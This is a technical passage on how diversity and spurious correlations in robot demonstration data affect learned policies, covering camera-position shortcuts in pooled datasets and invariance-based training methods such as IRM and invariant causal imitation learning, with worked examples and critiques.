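Demonstrations in new kitchens teach a policy which object to look at, but a policy that can already find a hole may need many more demonstrations to put a peg in it accurately. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot doing this task and varied how tightly the peg fitted. With 10 mm of clearance, the failure rate fell roughly as N^(−0.72), where N is the number of demonstrations, so doubling N removed 39% of the failures. With 4 mm of clearance, the exponent was −0.19, and doubling N removed only 12%.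 They estimate that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate grows faster than exponentially as the clearance P approaches a limit c, with log N rising in proportion to 1/(P − c). Better sensors and better demonstrations lower that limit.

Some variety does harm. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation* reports that differences between demonstrators, especially in how fast they move, can make it harder for a policy to learn. Correcting for them improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. Lin and colleagues had already advised their data collectors to do each task in an agreed way and in about the same time. This makes learning easier but removes variation that could have shown which parts of the movement were free to vary.

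*Physical AI* notes that controlled comparisons remain rare in robotics, but it cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computing power. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the amount of data, although how the examples relate to one another matters at least as much.

### Large datasets made of separate pieces

Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million robot recordings that many laboratories made independently. In simulation, they instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one laboratory's recordings and the can from another's, so the policies' actions seem to have depended on the scene rather than the instruction.

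To see why, Xing and colleagues measured how the recordings differ. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each recording in 27 sub-datasets into a list of numbers. Their diversity score for a sub-dataset is 1 divided by the average of exp(−t·distance²) over pairs of its images, where t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A sub-dataset full of near-duplicates gets a low score. A similar score for pairs of images from different sub-datasets measures how far apart those sub-datasets are.

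By this measure, each sub-dataset was much narrower than the collections that researchers use to train image models. This was true even of DROID, a robot dataset designed for variety. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with very little overlap. Of 182,158 task instructions, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

The same kind of separation appeared within individual sub-datasets, with different consequences. In one, the lighting changed from time to time while the tasks continued as before, which did no harm because the lighting was independent of the task. In another, people moved around in the background as the robot went from one task to the next, so background and task changed together. A third consisted of several unconnected scenes, each with its own tasks, so its visual variety was also tied to the task.

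### How much a nuisance feature gives away

Xing and colleagues use information theory to describe the problem. The entropy H of a feature measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. A feature with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. The mutual information I(x; η) is the number of bits by which knowing a nuisance feature η, such as the camera position, reduces the uncertainty about an essential feature x, such as the task.

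Suppose two laboratories contribute equally many recordings. Within each laboratory, x and η are independent, but the laboratories have no tasks and no camera positions in common. Let Z stand for the laboratory a recording came from, so H(Z) = 1 bit. The task reveals the laboratory, which gives

H(x) = 1 + ½[H(x₁) + H(x₂)],

where x₁ and x₂ are the tasks within each laboratory. The same holds for η. The camera position also reveals the laboratory but gives no further information about the task, so I(x; η) = 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies. Writing C for the sum of the four within-laboratory entropies, they obtain

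2·I(x; η) / [H(x) + H(η)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each laboratory has a single task and a single camera position, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within each sub-dataset weakens the spurious correlation. The correlation is weaker when measured by the ratio, but the mutual information is still 1 bit, because with four tasks in each laboratory the camera position rules out half of the eight tasks. The policy has to use the instruction or the objects to choose among the remaining four. Training therefore encourages the policy to use the essential feature, but the shortcut is still available. If the first laboratory's camera films one of the second laboratory's tasks, the policy may still choose from the wrong four.

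The ratio can also fall without any such benefit. If each laboratory uses sixteen camera positions instead of four, C rises to 12 and the measure drops to 1/4, but every camera position still rules out the same four tasks. As long as the laboratories have nothing in common, more variety within them does not reduce the one bit.

### What overlap has to look like

Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the measure for sub-datasets that share some values:

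2·I(x; η) / [H(x) + H(η)] ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − S).

S is the sum of four fractions, one for each feature in each sub-dataset. Each is the fraction of recordings whose value for that feature also occurs in the other sub-dataset. When the sub-datasets share every value, S is 4 and the limit is zero, which would mean that no correlation is left.

A small example shows that this is not always so. Two laboratories each use a left and a right camera to film demonstrations of picking up a cup or a spoon. The first films 90% of its demonstrations from the left and devotes 90% to the cup. The second films 10% from the left and devotes 10% to the cup. Within each laboratory, camera and task are independent. But in the pooled data, 82% of the demonstrations filmed from the left involve the cup, compared with 18% of those filmed from the right. The measure is about 0.32, although the formula gives an upper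 bound of zero.

The proof assumes that a shared value gives no information about which sub-dataset an example came from, which is true only if the value is equally common in both. The limit holds if this condition is added. The same reasoning leads to a more useful rule. If the essential features have the same distribution in every sub-dataset and are independent of the nuisance features within each one, they are also independent of the nuisance features in the pooled data, even if the nuisance features differ completely between sub-datasets.

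Lin and colleagues' experiments were close to this arrangement. People did the same task in rooms that all looked different, and they put the objects in random places. A laboratory that can't match another's camera position can still use the same tasks in the same proportions.

### Tests with cameras and bridging demonstrations

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues simulated ten tasks in which a robot arm picks up a bowl from different places and puts it on a plate. They divided the tasks between two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera positions, and then tested three kinds of policy with the ranges swapped. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together made all three rely less on camera position. The policies stopped using this shortcut first and began to succeed at the task only with further variety.

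More bowl positions helped the two policies that received instructions but not the one that received only images. Without instructions, that policy had little to indicate which part of the image mattered.

Adding camera positions could also reduce success. In one comparison, Xing and colleagues went from two camera positions to ten by giving each task its own, and success with unfamiliar combinations fell to zero. If the ten tasks are equally common and five share each of the original positions, the camera position supplies 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task. When every task has its own position, it supplies all 3.3, so the dataset offers a better shortcut even though it looks more varied.

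Xing and colleagues then repeated the camera test on a real arm with π0, the large pretrained policy that had acted according to the camera position rather than the instruction. In the original training data, one camera filmed the robot putting a tissue bag on a plate and the other filmed it putting a snack bag there. As a remedy, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, which they call a bridge between the two sub-datasets. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the camera, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if the behaviour was mixed or unclear.

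| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic images from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The new demonstrations included neither of the combinations in the test, so the robot never saw the snack bag task from the tissue bag's camera during training. A policy could have fitted all the data by following the instruction for the third object and the camera for the other two, but π0 evidently learned a simpler rule. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one arm, a handful of objects and ten trials per condition, and another network might learn the more complicated rule.

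Newer policies still take the shortcut when the data allow it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) ran a similar test in simulation. Its standard policy never completed the requested task when the cameras were swapped, and had a shortcut score of 0.73. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that policies built on different pretrained vision-language models, which process images and text together, differed substantially in how readily they learned visual shortcuts.

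Xing and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why a policy would rely on the camera's position when the instruction predicts the action just as well. In a linear model whose weights all start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its feature and the action. Doubling the distance between the numbers that represent the two camera positions doubles this covariance, so the model learns to use camera position sooner. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more between laboratories than the instructions do. The argument covers only the start of training in a very simple model, but it fits the behaviour of the three policies that picked up the can.

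Filming several tasks in the same scene removes the shortcut more directly. *LangForce* (2026) compared an ordinary policy with one that never received the instruction. In three groups of simulated tasks where each scene had only one task, the policy without instructions succeeded 86% to nearly 100% of the time, not far behind the ordinary one. In a fourth group, where each scene had several possible tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary policy. High scores in the first three groups are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. *LangForce* also found that, on two large collections of real robot data, a policy without instructions reached about the same training error as one with them.

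### Making the variation synthetically

Collecting bridging demonstrations takes time and may be impossible if the original robot or room is no longer available. The alternative is to edit the recordings. In the last row of the camera table, Xing and colleagues used an image-generating model to redraw each picture as it would have looked from the other camera, and kept the recorded actions. This removed most of the shortcut, but it improved success less than real demonstrations of a third object did.

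They also tried swapping objects. A program cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place, and put the original elsewhere as a distraction. The shortcut score fell from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation and from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm. In this test they measured only whether the robot relied on the scene, not how often it finished the task.

Edits like these are safe only if the recorded action is still right afterwards. Changing the wallpaper is safe for nearly any task, but replacing a short bottle with a tall one may not be, because the robot might have to grasp it higher up. Synthetic variation also loses some of the advantage of real kitchens, because an editor has to decide what to change, while real kitchens vary in ways nobody has thought of.

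Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, changed only the appearance of robot videos. Their model generated new versions with different lighting and backgrounds, using the outlines in the originals to keep the movement the same. They then trained policies to pick up a toy and to fold clothes, and ran 20 trials in each test condition. A diffusion policy trained only on real recordings picked up the toy in 55% of trials in the familiar setting and in none with a new background. Adding synthetic videos raised these rates to 70% and 85%. It also raised the π0 policy's success rate with the toy against a new background from 5% to 85%.

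More synthetic data did not always make the policy more robust. Tong and colleagues computed a robustness score from the policy's prediction errors on familiar and altered videos. The score was 0 with no synthetic data, 56 with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, and 60 with twice as much synthetic as real. It fell to 37 at three times as much, rose to 54 at four times, and was 42 at five times. They describe the drop at three times as a point where training becomes unstable, but because the score recovered at four times, I doubt there is such a threshold. A more dependable finding is that error on familiar videos rose from 0.0021 to 0.0036 as soon as they added synthetic data, so the policy became less accurate on those videos as it became more robust.

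### Which variation helps

Variation helps when the nuisance features change independently of the essential ones. The following table shows this for a camera and a task. We assume that each camera records the same number of demonstrations and, in the second row, that the four camera-task combinations are equally common. The last column gives the best accuracy a policy can reach on the training data by guessing the task from the camera alone.

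| Demonstrations | Mutual information | Best guess from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cup from the left, spoon from the right | 1 bit | 100% |
| The same, with a fork filmed from both sides | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| Cup and spoon from both sides, but 90% of each from its usual side | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Cup and spoon equally often from both sides | 0 bits | 50% |

The second and third rows have almost the same mutual information, but the shortcut is much less useful in the second. Adding the fork leaves two equally likely tasks for each camera position, so a policy that relies on the camera position alone is wrong half the time. In the third row, such a policy is wrong only one time in ten, and training may do little to correct it. This may be why the third object worked so well for π0 even though camera position and task were still correlated.

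The design in the last row is still the safest, because it leaves no correlation to exploit and includes every combination. However, filming ten tasks from ten positions would take a hundred combinations. When that is too many, choosing the camera position at random for each demonstration makes task and position roughly independent without covering every combination. If that is also impractical, as when the recordings come from different laboratories, a few tasks that every laboratory demonstrates can link the datasets. The effort should go first to features that are likely to mislead the policy. *Teach and Grow* (2026) mentions a method that estimates which factor most needs more data. Another option is to add examples of the changes that make the policy's action drift.

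Random assignment is easy in a laboratory but much harder where large datasets are now recorded. Robot data are slow to collect. DROID took 50 people 12 months to record 350 hours in 564 scenes. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) avoid using a robot by having people wear phones on their heads while they work. The first release has 10,124 hours of video from 15,548 environments. But the contributors filmed their own jobs in their own workplaces, so watch repair takes place at a watchmaker's bench and bricklaying on a building site. With thousands of contributors, the data may include many different benches, which should stop a policy from relying on any particular one. The type of workplace will still be a good predictor of the type of work, unless some contributors do the same job in very different surroundings.

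Training on varied data may also help a network link different kinds of data that seem unrelated in the raw recordings. Researchers at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, compared how their policies represent videos of people and recordings of robots. Without pretraining, the two kinds of data formed separate groups inside the network. As the pretraining became more diverse, the groups overlapped more, and performance in new situations rose with the overlap. The pretraining data also grew in quantity, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect was due to diversity alone.

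## The case for keeping only relationships that hold everywhere

Ordinary training pools recordings of a task from thirty kitchens and ignores which kitchen each one came from, which discards evidence about which features matter. If the bowl predicts the reach well in one kitchen and poorly in the next, while the cup predicts it equally well in both, the reach probably depends on the cup. An invariance objective is a training goal that uses this evidence by favouring features whose relation to the action is the same in every training environment.

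In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues explain the idea with pictures of cows. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% of those from another. Grass is a good clue in both countries, but its strength varies, while a cow's shape is the same everywhere. Researchers usually shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, which makes the two sets alike but erases the differences that would have shown which clues were unstable.

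### Invariance as a mark of what is objective

Lopez-Paz, who also worked on the 2019 paper, defends the idea on philosophical grounds. The philosopher Robert Nozick defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or measuring method. In special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about the length of an object but agree about the space-time interval, which combines distance and time. By Nozick's definition, only the interval is objective. Nozick thought invariance also explains why people can check an objective fact from different angles, agree about it, and find that it holds whatever they believe.

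Another philosopher, James Woodward, argued that a generalisation describes a causal relationship if it stays true under at least some interventions. Such relationships are useful because they let people control things. The link between the brake light and braking fails this test, because switching on the light doesn't make the car brake.

A relationship is invariant only with respect to a list of admissible changes, which the definition doesn't supply. Lopez-Paz cites the philosopher of science Federica Russo, who found no "golden recipe" for choosing the environments in which to test a relationship. Nozick answered that scientists revise their lists of admissible changes and objective facts together as they learn more. A robot with a fixed set of recordings can't do that. Whether moving the bowl is admissible depends on the task, and whoever chooses the training environments has to make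 this judgement, whether or not they notice.

### A gauge that records the steering

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. It has three quantities, all zero on average:

X₁ has variance s

Y = X₁ + noise of variance s

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

Let X₁ be the bend in the road, Y the driver's steering action, and X₂ a dashboard gauge that records the action with a small error. The value of s depends on the road. On roads where s is higher, the bends vary more and the driver steers less regularly. The table shows the weights that least-squares regression gives each feature when predicting Y on two roads.

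| Features used | Road with s = 1 | Road with s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bend | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Bend and gauge | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 |

In a regression on one feature, the weight is the feature's covariance with Y divided by its own variance. This is s/s = 1 for the bend and 2s/(2s + 1) for the gauge. In a regression on both, each feature is an estimate of Y, with error variance s for the bend and 1 for the gauge, so the best combination gives them weights of 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1). Only the regression on the bend alone has the same weight on both roads, and the bend, unlike the gauge, causes the action.

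If the training data contain equal amounts from each road, ordinary training produces a rule that gives the bend a weight of 2/7 and the gauge 5/7. This rule has an average squared error of 0.71, compared with 2.5 for a rule that uses only the bend. But if the gauge jams at a reading of 20, the combined rule adds about 14 to every steering command, while the rule that uses only the bend is unaffected.

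Varying the roads doesn't solve this problem the way varying the bowl's position did. The cup determined the reach exactly, so once the bowl moved independently, its position gave no extra information. The gauge still does, because it records the driver's irregularities, which nobody could predict from the bend. As long as the gauge works on every training road, ordinary training will use it.

Training for the worst environment instead of the average gives a worse result here. The error is always larger on the road with s = 4, so minimising the worst error gives the gauge a weight of 4/5. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this kind of training is equivalent to ordinary training with the environments weighted differently. Another common approach keeps only features with the same distribution in every environment. It would discard the bend, because some roads have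 sharper bends than others.

### Invariant causal prediction

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned invariance into a statistical procedure in 2016. Their method, invariant causal prediction, predicts the target from each subset of the features and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. It then reports the features that appear in every subset that passes. If the relationships are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the environments differ through suitable interventions, the method recovers the true causes.

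The method needs a list of meaningful features, which a camera image doesn't provide. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features give more than a million. The test can also be too strict. In the steering example, the errors left after using the bend have variance 1 on one road and 4 on the other, so the correct subset fails, as do the other three. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method tended to reject most features, including real causes.

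### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), learns the features instead of choosing them from a list. It also allows the amount of noise to vary and requires only that the best prediction rule stay the same. It splits the predictor into a representation φ, which turns the input into features, and a rule w, which turns those features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the method is to

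minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̄∘φ) over all rules w̄, for every training environment e.

The first line is ordinary training. The constraint on the second line requires that, given the features in φ, using a different rule in any one environment would not improve the predictions there. If φ keeps only the bend, w = 1 is best on both roads and the constraint holds. If φ keeps only the gauge, the best w is 2/3 on one road and 8/9 on the other, so no single rule satisfies the constraint. A φ that discards everything also satisfies it, so the first line is still necessary.

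This problem is hard to solve, because checking any φ means finding the best rule in each environment separately. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty and

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ) + λ·(d/dw Rᵉ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ] over φ.

Here φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The first term is the error in environment e. The derivative in the second term measures whether scaling every prediction in that environment slightly up or down would reduce the error. If it would, φ is not the best rule there. Squaring the derivative penalises a mismatch in either direction, and λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for invariance. Fixing w at 1 also prevents a network from shrinking φ and enlarging w, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction.

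For the pooled steering rule, the derivative is +0.61 on the road with s = 1 and −0.61 on the road with s = 4, so its predictions should be smaller on the first road and larger on the second. The only linear rules with zero derivatives on both roads are the one that uses the bend alone and the one that always predicts zero, which has twice the error. With a large enough λ, the practical method therefore gets arbitrarily close to the right answer using two environments.

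### The coloured digits

To test the method on images, Arjovsky and colleagues took pictures of handwritten digits and labelled them 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

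| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM with the practical penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The network trained with the penalty came within about 6 points of one that never saw the colours. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the published settings for IRM came from a search that used test accuracy, while those for ordinary training did not. When they reran the experiment with randomly chosen settings and a squared-error loss, IRM still had clearly lower test error than ordinary training. However, when they chose among the trained networks using only the training environments, the chosen network did noticeably worse on the test images than always predicting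 zero. The penalty can work, but people without examples from the new environment may not be able to tell when it has.

### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough for the roads and the digits, but each of those examples has only one nuisance feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes what happens when there are more. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1. The essential features are Gaussian with mean y·μ, where μ is the same in every environment. The nuisance features are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ, where μₑ depends on the environment. The learner sees some function f of all the features and has unlimited data from each environment.

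Suppose f is linear and there are d nuisance dimensions and E environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the best solution under the IRM constraint is the correct one if and only if E is greater than d. With d or fewer environments, the best solution uses nuisance features and has a lower training error than the correct predictor.

A combination of clues can look invariant across two environments and fail in a third. For example, a robot must reach left (−1) or right (+1), and both the bowl's position and the lighting give a clue to this label. In the first kitchen, the bowl's position averages 1 times the label and the lighting averages 3 times. In the second, these strengths are swapped. Neither clue is stable, but their sum averages 4 times the label in both kitchens, so it looks invariant if the noise is also the same. In a third kitchen with strengths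 2 and 1, the sum averages only 3 times the label, and no other weighting of the two clues works in all three.

With too few environments, a predictor that ignores the essential features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the correct predictor, if the nuisance features are informative enough. Real kitchens differ in far more than 32 ways, so the 32 rooms in the pouring experiments would be far too few.

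The original guarantee is no more encouraging, because it can require many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that in a linear problem with n observed inputs, about n − r + n/r sufficiently different environments are enough, where r is the number of independent features the representation keeps. For 100 inputs and 10 features, that is 100 environments. Random halves of one dataset don't count as two environments, since they have the same distribution.

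Kamath and colleagues reach a much more favourable result by assuming that a few underlying parameters determine each environment, and that the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of those parameters. An analytic function is so smooth that its behaviour in any small region fixes its behaviour everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two different environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. If the probabilities are continuous but not analytic, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change beyond the range the learner has seen. The two-environment result also applies only to the full IRM constraint, and for the practical penalty their proof needs a continuous range of environments.

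More recent theory still needs such assumptions. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) proves two guarantees for a method that estimates which relationships are invariant. The first covers a fixed set of environments with unlimited data from each, but it concerns invariance only within that set. The second covers a growing number of environments with limited data from each, but it requires the truly invariant relationship to remain the best candidate after allowing for small-sample errors.

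Other work concerns ordinary training on several environments, without an invariance penalty. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Zheng and Teng showed earlier that year that a few environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently. Zheng adds a lower limit on the number of examples per environment, of the form a/E + b, where E is the number of environments, so more environments reduce the requirement but never below b. But the proof has a gap, because it assumes that one rule trained on all the environments fits them at least as well as separate rules for each, when the opposite is true. If two environments require opposite answers to the same input, one rule will be wrong half the time however many examples it has.

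The number of environments also doesn't show how they differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary the right nuisance factors. The red coaster in the pouring task is an example, because it always stayed beside the mug. An invariance objective would not have ruled out a policy that ignored the coaster and went by the mug.

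### Solutions that only look invariant

With camera images, the function f that turns features into pixels is not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor for this case that nearly satisfies the practical penalty but fails in new environments. They draw a ball around the typical nuisance values of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only the essential features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained predictor would.

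Very few training examples fall outside the balls. In one version of the theorem, with 100 nuisance dimensions, the share is at most about 4 in a million, and the penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. But in a new environment whose nuisance values are far from all the earlier ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the nuisance features there point strongly enough in the opposite direction, the predictor is wrong on almost every input.

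This proves that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training may well select it, because it has slightly lower error on the few examples outside the balls. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the network effectively memorise them. More overlap would make this harder, and full coverage of the possible environments would rule it out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then do just as well.

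### The gap between the constraint and the penalty

The practical penalty can also fail in a problem as simple as the coloured digits. Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and let the network predict a number between −1 and 1. In their example, the digit bit is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The table gives the error, which is half the average squared difference between prediction and label. Always predicting zero gives an error of 0.50.

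| Colour wrong | Ordinary training | Full IRM constraint | Practical penalty, very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The full constraint leads to a predictor that ignores colour, but the penalty leads to one that relies on colour even more than an ordinarily trained predictor does. This happens although the digit is the better clue in both training environments.

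This happens because the penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help. In the first training environment, the best prediction is 0.946 when digit and colour agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The predictor gives 0.956, which is slightly too high, and 0.294, which is too low. These two errors cancel in the derivative, and the errors also cancel in the second environment. Adding any number of environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time would not change the result. In trials with real networks on the coloured digits, IRM lost its advantage in this setting and did about as well as ordinary training.

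Even the full constraint can select the wrong predictor if more than one relationship is invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe a case with two features, each of which has a stable relation to the label. Predicting from the first gives an error of 0.47 in every environment. Predicting from the second gives a slightly lower error in the training environments but a higher one in some others. IRM selects the second because it compares only training errors. A stable relationship in a demonstrated task may therefore not be the one the demonstrator had in mind.

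### Text shortcuts in 2026

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), who tested the practical penalty on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They used book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and created shortcuts by inserting words that tended to match the label, by inserting words that depended on a hidden factor that also influenced the label, or by keeping mostly examples in which some feature happened to match the label. Each shortcut differed in strength between two training environments and reversed direction in the test.

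IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with inserted words, it raised test accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2%. But it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on new data of the same kind as the training data. Even a small difference between the training environments helped, and larger differences generally helped more.

Grunenwald and colleagues found the same pattern with a shortcut they had not inserted. They trained classifiers to tell a typically male profession from a typically female one using short biographies. The person's gender matched the profession's typical one in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 0% in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, the penalty raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, so it did not always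 produce a usable classifier.

A shortcut that had its own meaning was harder to remove without reducing accuracy. In film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted one actor's name mostly into positive reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. A weak penalty raised test accuracy slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, and reduced the average damage from a misleading name from 18.6 to 14.6 points. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the damage to 4.9 points, but accuracy fell to 70.4%. The 4.9-point figure is partly an artefact, because opposite effects in positive and negative reviews cancelled each other in the average.

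These results are consistent with the theorems. In each test, two environments differed mainly in one shortcut the experimenters had chosen, which put the test on the favourable side of Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the pretrained language network fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, so the network could not learn the disguised solutions possible in the non-linear case. The same researchers cite earlier work in which IRM helped little when the environments were existing genres of text, but more when researchers had built the environments around a known bias.

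### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

On standard image benchmarks, invariance methods have not shown a reliable advantage. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), Zhu, Deng and colleagues cite two comparisons on DomainBed, which tests classifiers on kinds of images absent from their training data. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point. In 2025, Teterwak and colleagues found that an improved version of ordinary training beat all the recent specialised methods. Lopez-Paz now concedes that the evidence for IRM's superiority was limited. He says this is because the optimisation is difficult and a single label contains little information.

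The benchmarks may not contain the problem that IRM was designed to solve. According to Zhu and colleagues, a single classifier can do well on all the kinds of images in most of them, because a dog has the same label in a photograph or a painting. This favours ordinary training, as Arjovsky and colleagues had already seen. If a rule makes no errors in any environment, it also has the lowest possible error on the pooled data, and enough varied data will lead ordinary training towards it. The cup-and-bowl task has such a rule, but the steering task does not, because the gauge improves predictions even for a learner that already uses the bend perfectly.

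A more general objection is that a large enough dataset would contain every correlation in every environment, making a separate invariance principle unnecessary. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments. That is a good reason to want invariant predictors, but it doesn't show that a penalty on the existing environments will find them.

For some tasks, invariance is the wrong goal because the right answer depends on the environment. Zhu and colleagues call this posterior drift and give the example of a sentence that one group of readers finds offensive and another doesn't. A household robot would face the same problem if one family kept its cups in a cupboard and another kept them on a shelf. If the robot ignored which home it was in, it would put the cups in the wrong place in at least one of them.

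In such cases, Zhu and colleagues recommend giving the learner information about the environment. They prove upper and lower limits on the greatest possible reduction in error. The upper limit is the share of cases in which this information changes the best answer. The lower limit is that share multiplied by the average margin in those cases, where the margin is how much more probable the best answer is than the runner-up. If the information changes the best answer in 20% of cases, with an average margin of 0.5, the greatest possible reduction in the error rate is between 10 and 20 percentage points.

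## Invariance methods applied to demonstrations

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for separate predictions, such as the labels of pictures. Mislabeling one picture doesn't change the next picture a classifier receives. But if a robot reaches too far to the left, its next image shows the arm in a different place, and every later image may differ too.

### Why a one-step penalty is not enough

The simplest way to use IRM here is to treat each recorded observation and action as a separate example and add the penalty to behavioural cloning. The penalty then measures whether a single rule is best in every training environment, but only on observations that the demonstrator's actions produced. If the drivers in two cities always kept to the middle of the lane, a policy could incur no penalty in either city without learning to steer back from the kerb. Its small errors may take it to the kerb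 and then build up, as Spencer and colleagues describe.

Invariance methods also have difficulty with nuisance features that the actions themselves produce. In every ordinary car, the dashboard light comes on after braking, so in similar traffic it predicts the driver's next action about equally well across cars. An invariance penalty therefore gives the learner no reason to ignore the light. The training data would need at least one car in which the light does not follow braking, for example because its bulb has failed.

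### Separating the state from the noise

Bica and colleagues designed invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL) for a learner that has recordings from several environments but can neither act in them nor consult the demonstrator. This situation is common in medicine, where testing a half-trained policy on patients would be dangerous.

ICIL turns each observation into two lists of numbers. One encoder, shared by all the environments, produces a state s that should contain the causes of the action. Each environment also has its own encoder, which produces a noise representation η. Training combines five goals:

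| Training goal | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Predict the demonstrator's action from s | Keeps the causes of the action in s |
| Prevent a classifier from telling which environment s came from | Removes features that differ between environments |
| Predict the next observation from s, η and the action | Preserves information about how the scene changes |
| Minimise the mutual information between s and η | Keeps nuisance features out of s |
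| Choose actions that should lead to observations like the demonstrator's | Keeps the policy in familiar situations |

The last goal is the main answer to the problem of later observations. Bica and colleagues first train an energy function that gives low values to observations like the demonstrator's and high values to others. During policy training, the policy chooses an action, the learned model predicts the next observation, and the energy of that prediction becomes part of the loss. An action that would take the car towards the kerb therefore increases the loss, even though no demonstrator drove there.

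This protection is limited because the model predicts only one step ahead, and always from an observation that the demonstrator reached. The model also learned from the same recordings as the policy, so its predictions are least reliable for actions that the demonstrator never took.

### What ICIL assumes

ICIL assumes that the environments differ only in their nuisance features. The state must have the same distribution in all of them, respond to actions in the same way, and require the same actions. Two kitchens can have different wallpaper and bowls, but the cup has to appear in the same range of places. If cups stand further back in one kitchen, the classifier can use the cup's position to tell the kitchens apart, and training will push the encoder to discard that position. IRM doesn't have this requirement, so it could keep the bend in the steering example.

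The nuisance features also have to differ between the training environments, so ICIL needs at least two environments and can't remove a feature that behaves identically in all of them.

Finally, the observations must include everything that affects the demonstrator's action and the next observation. That is a strong assumption in a hospital, where a doctor may respond to how hard a patient is struggling to breathe, which a table of hourly measurements may not record. The cause is then hidden from the learner, like the siren that a camera can't record, and none of the five goals can reveal it. Bica and colleagues give no bound on the error in new environments even when all the assumptions hold.

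### Results in control and intensive care

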